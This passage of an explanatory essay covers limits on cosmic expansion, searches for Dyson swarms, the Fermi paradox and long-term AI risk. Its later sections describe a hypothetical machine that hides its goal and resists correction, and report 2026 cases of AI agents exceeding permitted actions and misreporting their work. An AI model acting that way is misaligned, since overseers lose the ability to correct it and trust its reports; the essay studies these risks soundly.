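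Three galaxies a year is an enormous loss in absolute terms, but it is only one part in five billion of the total, so Ord concluded that there is little reason to rush. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a successful launch by one part in five billion. At that rate, it takes about 50 million years to lose 1% of the galaxies, which supports Bostrom's conclusion.

Speed matters much more than departure date. A spacecraft that maintains a tenth of the speed of light can go a tenth as far as light, so it can reach only a thousandth of the volume. A coasting craft reaches even less because it gradually slows down. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes would get about 4 billion light years from Earth, roughly half as far as they would if they kept their launch speed.

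A probe that went more than 8.25 billion light years, half the radius of the affectable universe, could never return or send a message home. After about 150 billion years, signals will no longer be able to travel even between neighbouring groups of galaxies, so a mind that spread this widely would become many separate minds. These limits depend on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate, which Ord notes is well supported but not settled.

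### Why growth has to slow down

The speed of light also limits how quickly a civilisation can grow. Suppose that a civilisation fills a sphere of radius R and that its resources are proportional to the sphere's volume, (4/3)πR³. If the edge moves outwards at speed v, the volume increases by 4πR²v a year. Dividing the increase by the volume gives the growth rate:

r = 4πR²v / ((4/3)πR³) = 3v/R.

To keep r constant as R increases, the edge has to move faster and faster. It would have to move faster than light once the radius exceeded

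R = 3c/r.

Growth of 2% a year would have to slow down after 3/0.02 = 150 light years, and growth of 3% after only 100. Even growth of 0.1% a year would have to slow down after 3,000 light years, well before the civilisation had filled the Milky Way.

A civilisation whose energy use grew by 2% a year would reach this limit surprisingly soon. At that rate, humanity's energy use would match the Sun's output in about 1,500 years. Using the full output of the roughly 60,000 stars within 150 light years would take only about 550 years more.

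After that, growth could never be faster than 3c/R a year, a limit that falls as the sphere gets bigger. Most of the Milky Way's stars lie in a disc about 1,000 light years thick, so a settlement much larger than that could expand only sideways, and the limit would drop to 2c/R. At a radius of 50,000 light years, this is 0.004% a year, and resources would take more than 17,000 years to double.

A civilisation could also grow by making better use of what it already had. But the Landauer limit restricts how much computing a swarm can do with the energy from a given star, so this would only delay the slowdown.

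### Competition at the frontier

When growth depends on new territory, arriving first matters. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled settlers who land at a star, build up resources there and then launch "seeds" towards other stars. He assumed that settlers continue to want different things for many generations. He also assumed that they travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, so no one can enforce a claim to an empty star and the first to arrive take it.

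Under these conditions, the settlers at the front will be those who spread as fast as anyone can, whatever the first settlers wanted. On average, only one of the seeds launched from each star at the front will survive to settle another. If two survived, their parents could have launched a little sooner or aimed a little farther and still had one survive, and the descendants of settlers who did so would pull ahead. The front is stable only when its settlers can't spread any faster by giving up something else.

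Competition would also favour very tough seeds. Suppose only one seed in a trillion survives the journey. If a better design halved the danger in each light year, one in a million would survive, so launching a single tough seed would give settlers a better chance of success than launching 100,000 plain ones.

Hanson compared the colonisation front to a wildfire, which burns the kindling but leaves most of the thick trunks. Settlers would use up whatever supported rapid growth and ignore resources that took too long to exploit, possibly including most of a star's light. Those who fell behind would hurry after the front instead of building a lasting civilisation, so the region behind it might look almost empty.

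This selection needs many generations to work. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, at most a few launches separate the first swarm from the last colony, which leaves little time for the settlers' aims to change. But *Space races* points out that their plan is not designed for maximum speed, and that competition within a civilisation might lead to different strategies. Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. A mind that copied its goals exactly into every probe would be an extreme case of coordination.

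Even without coordination, the fastest settlers could care about more than speed. A group that wanted to create happy lives could spread as fast as its rivals and create those lives later, in territory it held. It would fall behind only if keeping that aim slowed it down. But if the race used up most of the useful resources, the group would have little left for creating happy lives.

### Computers in orbit

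In early 2026 SpaceX described the first steps of such an expansion as a business plan. On 30 January it applied to the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites to work as data centres, 500 to 2,000 kilometres above the Earth. About 15,000 working satellites were in orbit at the time. The application called the project a first step towards a Kardashev Type II civilisation. On 2 February SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and said that their mission was "scaling to make a sentient sun".

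In the announcement, Musk argued that solar power is nearly constant in orbit and that data centres need more electricity than Earth can easily supply. He expected space to become the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. Launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity annually. Later, factories on the Moon could build satellites and an electromagnetic launcher could send them into deep space, much as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury.

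The systems launched by then were much smaller. In May 2025 a Chinese rocket launched 12 satellites, the first of a planned network of 2,800 that would process data in orbit. In November the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite of about 60 kilograms carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres use by the thousand. The company used it to run one of Google's small language models and to train an even smaller one.

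Many engineers doubted that orbital data centres would soon be practical, often because they would be hard to cool. Space has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A flat panel at 300 K radiates about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides. A 100-kilowatt satellite would need about 110 square metres of radiator, and more if sunlight warmed the panel. This is awkward but possible, since its solar panels would have to be even larger.

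Cost and upkeep may be harder problems. Radiation causes errors in chips, broken parts would be hard to replace, and a million satellites would greatly increase the risk of collisions. Google, which planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027, estimated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram for data centres in orbit to compete with those on Earth. It thought this might happen by the mid-2030s, several years later than Musk's date.

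Even Musk's full programme would make little progress towards a sentient sun if every satellite came from Earth. Adding 100 gigawatts a year, it would take 3.8 quadrillion years to match the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm takes 31 years because its collectors power the production of more collectors. By early 2026, no one had built anything in space that could do that.

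## What the silent sky says, and the danger of meeting other minds

Another civilisation could have taken apart a planet like Mercury billions of years ago, because many stars in the Milky Way are billions of years older than the Sun. A probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about a million years. If hyperintelligent minds arise and spread, we should therefore see what they have built, but we have found no confirmed sign of them. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was.

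In 1975 Michael Hart argued that we see no one because we are alone in the Milky Way. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), Griffith, Wright and colleagues concluded from his reasoning that most galaxies should be either empty of spacefaring species or full of them, because filling a galaxy takes little time compared with its age. Reaching other stars also seems easier than enclosing one. Humanity would need about 10¹⁷ times as many solar panels as it has now to cover the Sun, but its farthest probes would have to go only a few thousand times as far as they have so far to reach the nearest star.

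### Dick's intelligence principle

Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, argued in 2003 that most old civilisations are probably machines. His "intelligence principle", as Curtis and colleagues describe it, is that gaining and passing on knowledge is the main force in cultural evolution. A culture that can make itself more intelligent will therefore do so, and given enough time it will build non-biological minds. Most civilisations would have had enough time, if they last. If they typically survive for a million years after inventing radio, only one in 5,000 is still in its first two centuries, as we are.

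Dick's principle generalises from one species, and even in that species many societies have valued tradition or faith above new knowledge. It also doesn't predict what we would see. A machine that wanted knowledge might turn a galaxy into computers, or it might spend a million years studying one ocean using very little power.

### Searches for waste heat

A mind that never sends a message must still get rid of its heat. At 300 K, most of this heat would leave as infrared light with a wavelength of around 10 micrometres. NASA's WISE telescope mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres, and astronomers have searched its data for objects that give off too much heat. They measure the excess as

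γ = power radiated as waste heat ÷ total starlight.

Griffith and colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies for Kardashev Type III civilisations, roughly a thousand times as many galaxies as the only earlier search of this kind. No galaxy gave off enough infrared light for a civilisation to be turning more than 85% of the starlight into waste heat, and only 50 gave off enough for the share to be above 50%. Dust also absorbs starlight and radiates it as heat, so the infrared light from all 50 may be natural. The search is good evidence that civilisations using nearly all the light of their galaxy are rare, but it could have missed one that used a third of the light.

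Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, has looked for swarms around single stars. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, compared stars with 220,745 models in which a partial Dyson swarm dims a star and radiates the missing light as heat. They narrowed down the sample as follows:

| Test | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within 300 parsecs (about 980 light years) | about 5 million |
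| Detected by WISE at both 12 and 22 micrometres | about 320,000 |
| Brightness at each wavelength fits a swarm model | 11,243 |
| Not inside a cloud of gas and dust | 5,732 |
| No other sign of a natural cause, such as youth | 5,137 |
| Infrared signal well above the noise | 368 |
| Passed inspection by eye | 7 |

All seven are M dwarfs, which are small, cool, red stars. Any Dyson swarms around them would cover between 3% and 16% of each star. Suazo and colleagues warned that brightness measurements alone could not prove that a Dyson swarm exists.

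The main alternative was a dusty galaxy behind each star. WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a star and a galaxy can look like one object. Suazo and colleagues put the chance of such an alignment at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per star. They multiplied this by the roughly 200,000 stars with a strong enough infrared signal and expected about two alignments. That is probably too low. A galaxy behind a star supplies the infrared signal itself, so the calculation should start with all five million stars, which gives about 55 alignments. Most of these would have failed the later tests, but it would not be surprising if seven had passed.

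### What happened to the seven candidates

Within weeks, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. M dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves, but galaxies with active black holes often do. Ren and colleagues proposed that hot dust-obscured galaxies, in which a black hole heats thick dust, explained all seven candidates.

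They overestimated how common these galaxies are by a factor of 3,600, because they wrote the density of one per 31 square degrees as 9 × 10⁻⁶ per square arcsecond instead of per square arcminute. At the correct density, only one or two of the five million stars should have such a galaxy within 6 arcseconds. But in a separate 2024 estimate, the astronomer Andrew Blain found enough of them to explain all seven. Other kinds of dusty galaxy could also account for some.

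Better observations settled several cases. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) presented sharper images of the source near G. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) then compared the positions of the other stars with the centres of their infrared glow in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) studied the stars in *Project Hephaistos* and found them ordinary, with none of the signs of youth that might have explained a disc of dust. The James Webb Space Telescope observed two of the candidates, and *Project Hephaistos* (2026) reported the results.

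| Candidate | Evidence | Likely source of the infrared light |
|---|---|---|
| A | a radio source almost in line with the star | probably a background galaxy |
| B | radio and infrared sources about 3 arcseconds from the star | very likely a background galaxy |
| C | a faint galaxy 3.6 arcseconds from the star, where the infrared light is centred | very likely that galaxy |
| D | Webb images and spectrum | a hot dust-obscured galaxy |
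| E | Webb images and spectrum | a dusty galaxy forming many stars |
| F | only marginal signs of a background object | unknown |
| G | an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star | that galaxy |

Ren and colleagues found no obvious contamination in candidate D, but Webb later found a galaxy within about one arcsecond of the star. The absence of obvious contamination in older images is therefore weak evidence for a swarm around F or any of the three candidates the project has since identified.

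If the Milky Way has 100 billion stars, the survey's five million are about one in 20,000 of them, so it can't rule out a few isolated swarms. It is stronger evidence against a mind that has filled the galaxy with partial swarms, because many of the nearest stars would then have one. Complete swarms would hide their stars, so finding them requires a different search. Richard Carrigan published one in 2009 that examined about 11,000 infrared sources and found only a few weak candidates.

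The Dyson Minds workshop recommended looking for unusual objects in existing astronomical data, including the Event Horizon Telescope's images of gas around giant black holes. Curtis and colleagues calculate that a swarm of collectors catching a tenth of the light around a black hole of ten million solar masses could glow about as brightly as the dust that usually surrounds one. Astronomers could distinguish the two by their spectra, because dust leaves marks at particular wavelengths and a swarm should not. Collectors crossing in front of the hot disc might also cause sharp, repeated dips in its X-rays.

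The workshop also considered minds that hide, perhaps by beaming their waste heat out of the plane of the galaxy. Hiding would make such a mind somewhat less efficient. It also makes the idea harder to test, because no observation could count against the existence of an alien mind that conceals itself perfectly.

### Why the sky might look empty

The economist Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, uses a simple formula to compare explanations. The expected number of civilisations that spread across a galaxy is

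N × p × q.

N is the number of planets where life could start, p is the chance that such a planet produces beings like us, and q is the chance that those beings go on to spread. N may be more than 7 × 10²⁰ in the observable universe, so if hardly anyone has spread, at least one of p and q must be tiny. Robin Hanson called whatever makes it so small the Great Filter. We have already passed the filter if p is tiny, but it is still ahead of us if q is. This is why Bostrom hoped that no one would find life on Mars. If life had started independently on two neighbouring planets, the origin of life would probably not be the filter, and a danger ahead of us would be more likely.

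Naudé thinks the chance that humanity is alone is almost zero, because there are so many planets. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed what is wrong with this reasoning in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018). Suppose that a star must meet nine conditions to produce a civilisation, and that each has a one-in-ten chance. One star in a billion meets all nine, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations and almost certainly has at least one. Now suppose that we don't know the nine chances, and that each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%. The average is still 100 civilisations, because a few combinations of chances produce very large numbers, but there is about a 21% chance that the galaxy is empty.

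Sandberg, Drexler and Ord repeated this with ranges that reflect what scientists know. Given that we see no one, they put the chance that we are alone at between 53% and 99.6% for the Milky Way, and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. These figures depend on taking seriously the possibility that life almost never starts. We have no direct evidence that life is that rare, or that it is common. This explanation has a great advantage over most others because it doesn't require every alien civilisation to behave in the same way.

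Hanson and three colleagues proposed in 2021 that fast-spreading civilisations do exist but are far away. They started from the date of our own appearance. If life must pass n very unlikely steps to reach our level, the chance that it has done so by time t is proportional to tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear long after now. Hanson and his colleagues suggested that we are early because later ones will never get the chance, since others will already have taken their planets. Their model has three inputs:

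- the number of hard steps, which they estimated from the history of life on Earth;
- how often fast-spreading civilisations appear, which they set by assuming that our date is typical of theirs;
- how fast they spread, which must be a large fraction of the speed of light, because otherwise we would probably see some.

They concluded that such civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Naudé cites Hanson's earlier estimate of about 500 million years.

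Half the universe could be occupied without our noticing if the occupiers spread at close to the speed of light. Suppose a civilisation sets out towards us from a billion light years away at 90% of that speed. If we ignore the expansion of space, its first light reaches us after a billion years and its settlers arrive only 111 million years later. Anyone here could see it coming only during that short period.

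The model assumes that planets around small stars can stay habitable for far longer than Earth. If flares from these stars strip away their planets' air, humanity's early appearance is much less surprising, and there is less need to invoke distant aliens to explain it. The model also treats humanity as a typical member of a group that no one has observed.

### Whether AI destroys civilisations early

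The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed in 2024 that artificial superintelligence is the Great Filter. In an article for The Conversation, he imagined nations handing military power to competing AI systems, which then destroy everyone before humans have settled a second planet. He counted from 1960, when humanity could first exchange signals between stars, to about 2040, when he expects superintelligence. From this, he estimated that a technological civilisation typically lasts less than 100 years, so only a handful exist in the Milky Way at any time.

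The obvious objection is that a machine that destroyed its makers would still be there, and could spread and be seen. Garrett answers that the war might destroy the AI systems too. It might, but this would have to happen almost every time. If five civilisations exist at once and each lasts 100 years, a new one appears every 20 years. At that rate, 250 million would have come and gone in the past five billion years. A single surviving machine that set out to spread could have filled the galaxy by now. We see no sign of that, so fewer than about one civilisation in 250 million can have left such a machine.

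It is hard to believe that war destroys civilisations so reliably. Garrett could avoid this problem by assuming that civilisations rarely arise, but then their rarity would explain the silence without AI. His proposal is more plausible as a warning about humanity's future than as an explanation for the silence.

The same difficulty affects the idea that alien minds are all hiding, or all sleeping until the universe cools. Hiding or sleeping may be sensible for some minds, but a single mind that did neither could fill a galaxy.

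### The danger from alien machines

Naudé argues that any advanced civilisation we met would probably be a machine, and that it would threaten our survival. His first argument is the Dark Forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, in which civilisations hide because any of the others might attack. Naudé presents it as a game in which Earth first decides whether to broadcast. If it does, an older civilisation can reply, stay silent or strike. Replying and staying silent are worth nothing to either side, while a strike destroys Earth and benefits the attacker by removing a future rival. The attacker therefore strikes, so Earth should not broadcast.

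This conclusion comes from the payoffs that Naudé chose. Let s be the value of removing a possible rival, g what the attacker could gain from contact, and r the expected cost of revealing itself to others by attacking. A strike makes sense only if

s > g + r.

Naudé sets g and r to zero in the game, although he says elsewhere that a strike might give away the attacker's position. No one has evidence about the size of any of the three. Silence might not protect us anyway. Earth's air has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, and a large enough telescope could detect it from other stars. A nearby civilisation that destroyed every planet that might one day produce a rival would have had plenty of time to destroy ours.

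A hostile mind could attack without travelling. Naudé mentions that it could broadcast a harmful program, or instructions for a machine that turns out to be a bomb. The message would move at the speed of light and take few resources to send, but it would work only if someone ran the program or built the machine.

Naudé's second argument is that an alien machine spreading to gain resources or forestall rivals might take the solar system without any particular hostility towards us. He concedes that this may project human habits onto machines, which might prefer to cooperate or avoid one another. They might also have no need to travel if they could study distant places with telescopes and make whatever they wanted at home.

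Naudé concludes from these arguments that people should develop AI faster, so that it can detect and resist alien machines. This does not follow from his own figures. If the meeting is about 500 million years away, a century spent making AI safer would use one five-millionth of the time left. Building a dangerous machine in a hurry could end humanity long before any alien arrived.

### The cosmic host

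Bostrom's "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" (2024) also considers powerful minds that no one has seen, but recommends deferring to them rather than defending against them. It uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe, the builders of a simulation we live in, or supernatural beings. Bostrom argues that if they share norms, a superintelligence built on Earth should respect those norms. It would be imprudent to offend minds that may be far more powerful, and their norms might also have moral force. He adds that the host might want us to build superintelligence, which could be better than people at working out the norms.

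Members of the host might be too far apart to exchange messages, but they could still coordinate by predicting one another. Suppose two distant minds make decisions in nearly the same way, and each could protect something the other values while giving up little. If one decides to do this, its decision is evidence that the other will too. The evidence gets weaker the more their reasoning differs.

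Bostrom offers the idea tentatively, and it needs several things to be true:

- other minds of this kind exist;
- they reason similarly enough to coordinate;
- they care about places they don't control;
- their shared preferences give us a reason to act;
- a machine built on Earth could discover those preferences.

No direct evidence supports any of these. Discussion of the essay in 2026 focused particularly on whether advanced minds would reason alike. Octopuses and people both solve problems well but evolved very different ways of doing it, and minds from another planet could differ from us even more. In early tests, different families of language models responded differently to Bostrom's questions and mostly kept a human-centred outlook. But those models all learned from human writing, so the tests provide little evidence of how aliens would reason.

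The more varied the host is, the fewer norms all its members could share. The most likely shared norms are general, such as avoiding extreme suffering and preferring choices that can be reversed, and people already have good reasons to accept those. The idea would make a practical difference mainly if a machine claimed that the host required something people would otherwise reject. People would have no way to check the claim, and a machine with bad goals would have a reason to make it.

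## The danger of one wrong goal spread everywhere

A machine from Earth might be the first to fill the Milky Way with something worthless. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted that machines designing better machines would lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. By 1965 his condition was instead that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. The two conditions can conflict, because a docile machine would obey a harmful order that a machine aiming to serve people might refuse. The machine aiming to serve people might also refuse a sensible order because it had misunderstood what serving them means.

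In 1951, Alan Turing suggested a cruder safeguard, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), of keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. That might work on a single computer, but it would be little use against copies spread around thousands of stars.

### Intelligence and goals

We can infer little about what a mind wants from how intelligent it is. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is something a mind wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A superintelligent machine could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Bostrom allowed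 a few exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward, but the reward is set from outside. If someone replaced a reward for curing diseases with a reward for spreading them, AIXI would pursue the new goal just as skilfully. Stuart Armstrong began his argument in *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* with AIXI. He then argued that people who could build a machine of human-level intelligence could give it any of an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly.

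This shows what people could build, but they may not be able to build it on purpose. Today's developers train a neural network until it behaves well in tests, rather than writing a goal into a separate part of the program. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Bostrom noted that the thesis does not imply that it is easy to give a machine any particular goal.

Guesses about what a cosmic mind would want often reflect the interests of the people who make them. According to Scientific American, the physicist Freeman Dyson thought it would seek knowledge, while the novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined it creating universes as works of art.

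### Whether a wise enough mind would be good

Many people hope that a mind much wiser than ours would be kinder. The best basis for this hope is moral realism, the view that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If cruelty is wrong in the way that 7 is prime, a hyperintelligent mind could presumably discover that, but the discovery would make it kinder only if it also changed what the mind wanted.

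The philosopher David Hume thought that no belief can motivate someone to act by itself. On his view, someone who believes a glass contains poison will put it down only if she also wants to live. Many moral realists disagree, and think that anyone who fully understood why cruelty is wrong would have some motive to avoid it. A forum post, *The Domain of Orthogonality*, argues that if moral truths motivate people by themselves, they rule out a large share of the combinations of goals and intelligence that Bostrom allows.

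Bostrom replied that a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to fully understand moral truths. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

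Planning and prediction are the abilities that would make a machine dangerous, so this reply is more than a trick of definition, even though Bostrom counts only those abilities as intelligence. To rule out the danger, a realist would have to show that no mind could become very good at engineering and strategy without being moved by morality. Human history suggests otherwise, because many brilliant conquerors have been cruel. A machine would also need to know what people consider right to predict their behavior, but it could learn their morality without adopting it, as an anthropologist learns the rules of a religion without joining it.

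The people who changed their minds about slavery were already capable of sympathy, which moral arguments could appeal to, but a machine might have nothing similar. Some people see the abolition of slavery as evidence that minds become better as they learn more, but this may not be true of machines.

Lovelock was hopeful for a more practical reason. He expected electronic beings to keep the peace with organic life because both would need the Earth to stay cool, and living things help to cool it. This gives machines a reason to preserve forests and plankton, but not necessarily people. It would also disappear once the machines could cool themselves another way or had left Earth.

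### How a mistake becomes permanent

Suppose that engineers want a machine to make people happy, and train it to raise the number of people who report being happy. While the machine is weak, it can do this only by helping people, so no one notices anything wrong. A much stronger machine might discover that a tiny program that repeats "I am happy" counts as a person and costs far less to look after. The mistake could then spread in three steps:

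1. The machine gathers matter and energy, because more computers can run more of these programs.
2. It resists correction. If the engineers changed its goal, it would run fewer of the programs in future, so by its present goal the change would be a loss. It might behave well until they could no longer interfere.
3. It puts the same goal into every successor and every probe it builds.

Omohundro's argument about resources explains the first step. Bostrom, who calls this pattern instrumental convergence, explains the second by applying the same reasoning to survival and to keeping the same final goals. He thought that for software, keeping its goals might matter more than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little if one copy is deleted, as long as another copy pursues the same goal.

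Correcting the mistake after the probes had left would be difficult even if they were willing to accept a correction. If they travelled at 99% of the speed of light and the engineers sent a correction a century after launch, it would take another 9,900 years to reach them. By then, any probes sent to nearby stars could have built many generations of successors. The probes would also have the same reason as the original machine to ignore the message.

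The argument assumes that the machine has strong and stable final goals. John Danaher pointed out in *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) that Bostrom relied on the possibility of such goals when he answered his critics. A machine with weak or shifting goals might not defend them so consistently. Bostrom also described cases in which an agent would change its own goals, either to persuade others that it would keep a promise or because it already wanted to become more compassionate. Engineers could try to use the second kind of case by building a machine that wanted people to be able to correct it, but they would have to succeed before the machine was strong enough to stop them.

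### Control of AI systems in 2026

In 2026 developers were struggling to keep much weaker systems within their instructions. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some training for two weeks. It also designed a test of whether a model would go beyond what it was allowed to do when a task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards in the released product, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did in the test.

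On 28 September, however, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist at difficult tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had also sued the company, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control".

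These systems overstepped while doing tasks people had given them, which is weaker evidence than a machine pursuing a lasting goal of its own would be. But GPT-6.1 Astra's regression is a bad sign for any plan in which each machine builds the next, because the previous model's good behaviour did not carry over.

### How long a goal could last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) ask how stable a society could become once people have AGI. They call a feature of the long-term future "locked in" if it was in real doubt until some event removed most of that doubt. They conclude that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

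The first requirement is to preserve the goal. A written constitution leaves many questions open, and no one can ask its authors about a technology they never imagined. An institution could instead store an entire mind that understood the founders' wishes and could judge new cases. To protect the stored mind from random damage, it could keep several copies of each bit and regularly restore them all to the majority value. If there is an odd number n of copies, and each independently has a small chance p of flipping between repairs, the chance that the majority is wrong is about

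C(n, (n+1)/2) × p^((n+1)/2).

C(n, (n+1)/2) is the number of ways to choose a bare majority of the copies. If p is 1%, the results are:

| Copies of each bit | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion |
| 101 | about 1 in 10⁷³ |

With 101 copies and yearly repairs, the chance of even one wrong bit in a stored mind of 125 terabytes would be about 10⁻⁴⁶ over a trillion years. This assumes that the copies fail independently. An asteroid could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also need to keep copies far apart.

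The second requirement is harder to meet. Error correction prevents accidental changes, but a mind can also change its values by learning. For example, a rule that protects "people" becomes unclear once engineers can simulate them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original mind for each difficult case, presenting the facts to several copies in different orders, and taking a majority vote. Copies that had learned little could also supervise those that had learned a lot. If some idea kept changing the copies' values, the institution could prevent them from encountering it, or stop philosophical inquiry altogether.

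The third requirement is power. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and enable it to defend itself. They also assume that engineers can give AGI roughly the intended goals. The machines would not need to be superintelligent or as efficient as less reliable ones, because a dominant institution could ban its competitors.

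No government has lasted anywhere near a million years. Finnveden and colleagues attribute this to invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and revolt, and argue that AGI could remove each of these causes. The death of leaders may matter less than it seems. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which they mention, found that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if people didn't age.

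They list several things that could still end the lock-in:

- a more powerful alien civilisation;
- the exhaustion of usable resources;
- a physical event that affected the whole universe;
- moral reflection, if it leads very different minds to the same conclusions and the institution allows it.

Leaving aside disruption by aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. Their case that goals could be stored is strong, but they admit that their case for preventing drift is weaker. Size makes drift harder to prevent. A settlement a million light years away couldn't get a timely answer from a central judge on a difficult case, so it would have to interpret the goal for itself, and its interpretation might drift.

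Finnveden and colleagues wrote about what is feasible but said little about how likely it is. Later work at the research group Forethought addressed that question. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a small group with loyal AI systems might seize a country, because it would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. If they are right, lock-in might not require broad agreement. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in "Persistent Path-Dependence" (2025) that AGI-run institutions and the settlement of space could make events within our lifetimes matter for the very long run.

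### When the founders are wrong

Lock-in could be a disaster even if the machines did exactly what their founders wanted. Many leaders of the major powers in 1750 saw nothing wrong with slavery. If those powers had built such an institution, and its machines had faithfully preserved those leaders' values, the machines would still be enforcing slavery today. Better engineering would only have made it last longer. Our generation is probably making a comparable mistake, as every earlier one did.

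The mistake might not look like a disaster to the people living with it. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argued in "No Easy Eutopia" (2025) that a future could seem wonderful and still lose most of its possible value through a single moral error. For example, a society of contented people might depend on the labour of software that suffers but cannot complain.

One solution is to leave some things open to change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. But the founders would have to decide who could vote and what counted as reflection, and they could get those decisions wrong too. Refusing to fix anything would also be risky, because a later group might lock in something worse.

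### Vast suffering

A universe full of sand counters would be a terrible waste, but if they felt nothing, no one there would suffer. "Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering" (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, discusses worse dangers, called suffering risks or s-risks, in which suffering would far exceed all that has ever occurred on Earth. Brian Tomasik had discussed many of the possibilities in "Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering" (2011).

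Suffering could be a by-product of other goals. A machine might simulate millions of societies to predict how aliens would behave, or train its workers with something like pain. Settlers who loved nature could fill planets with wild animals, most of which might die young from hunger or disease, as most do on Earth. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" estimates that the Virgo Supercluster has room for 10³⁸ simulated people at once. Even a billionth of that capacity could hold 10²⁹ suffering minds, about a billion billion times the number of people who have ever been born.

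Conflict is another possible cause. A rival could blackmail a mind that cares about happiness, but not one that cares only about sand, by threatening to create miserable minds. The rival might carry out the threat to make its next one believable.

The third possible cause is malice. A ruler who hated some group, or believed that sinners deserved eternal punishment, could order machines to make them suffer forever. Past tyrannies have ended partly because tyrants die and guards change sides, but lock-in would remove both of these causes of change.

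Tomasik also warned about near misses, machines with almost the right goal. While a machine with a goal unrelated to people has little reason to create beings that can suffer, a near miss might fill galaxies with people and get one important detail of their lives wrong. The mistake could be as small as a misplaced minus sign. In 2019, OpenAI researchers training a language model on human ratings accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write fluent text of the kind people had rated worst.

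The obvious reply is that happiness could be just as vast as suffering. Scientific American mentions the physicist Frank Tipler, who imagined a godlike machine bringing every creature that ever lived back to life in a paradise. Almost everyone wants to be happy, while few people want suffering for its own sake, so a powerful civilisation would probably create more happiness than suffering.

Whether that would be enough depends on how we compare the two. Suppose that a share s of all minds suffer and the rest are happy, that the suffering is k times as intense as the happiness, and that a unit of suffering matters w times as much as a unit of happiness. The whole is then bad if

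s × k × w > 1 − s.

If k and w are both 1, more than half of all minds would have to suffer. If only 1% suffer, k × w would have to be more than 99.

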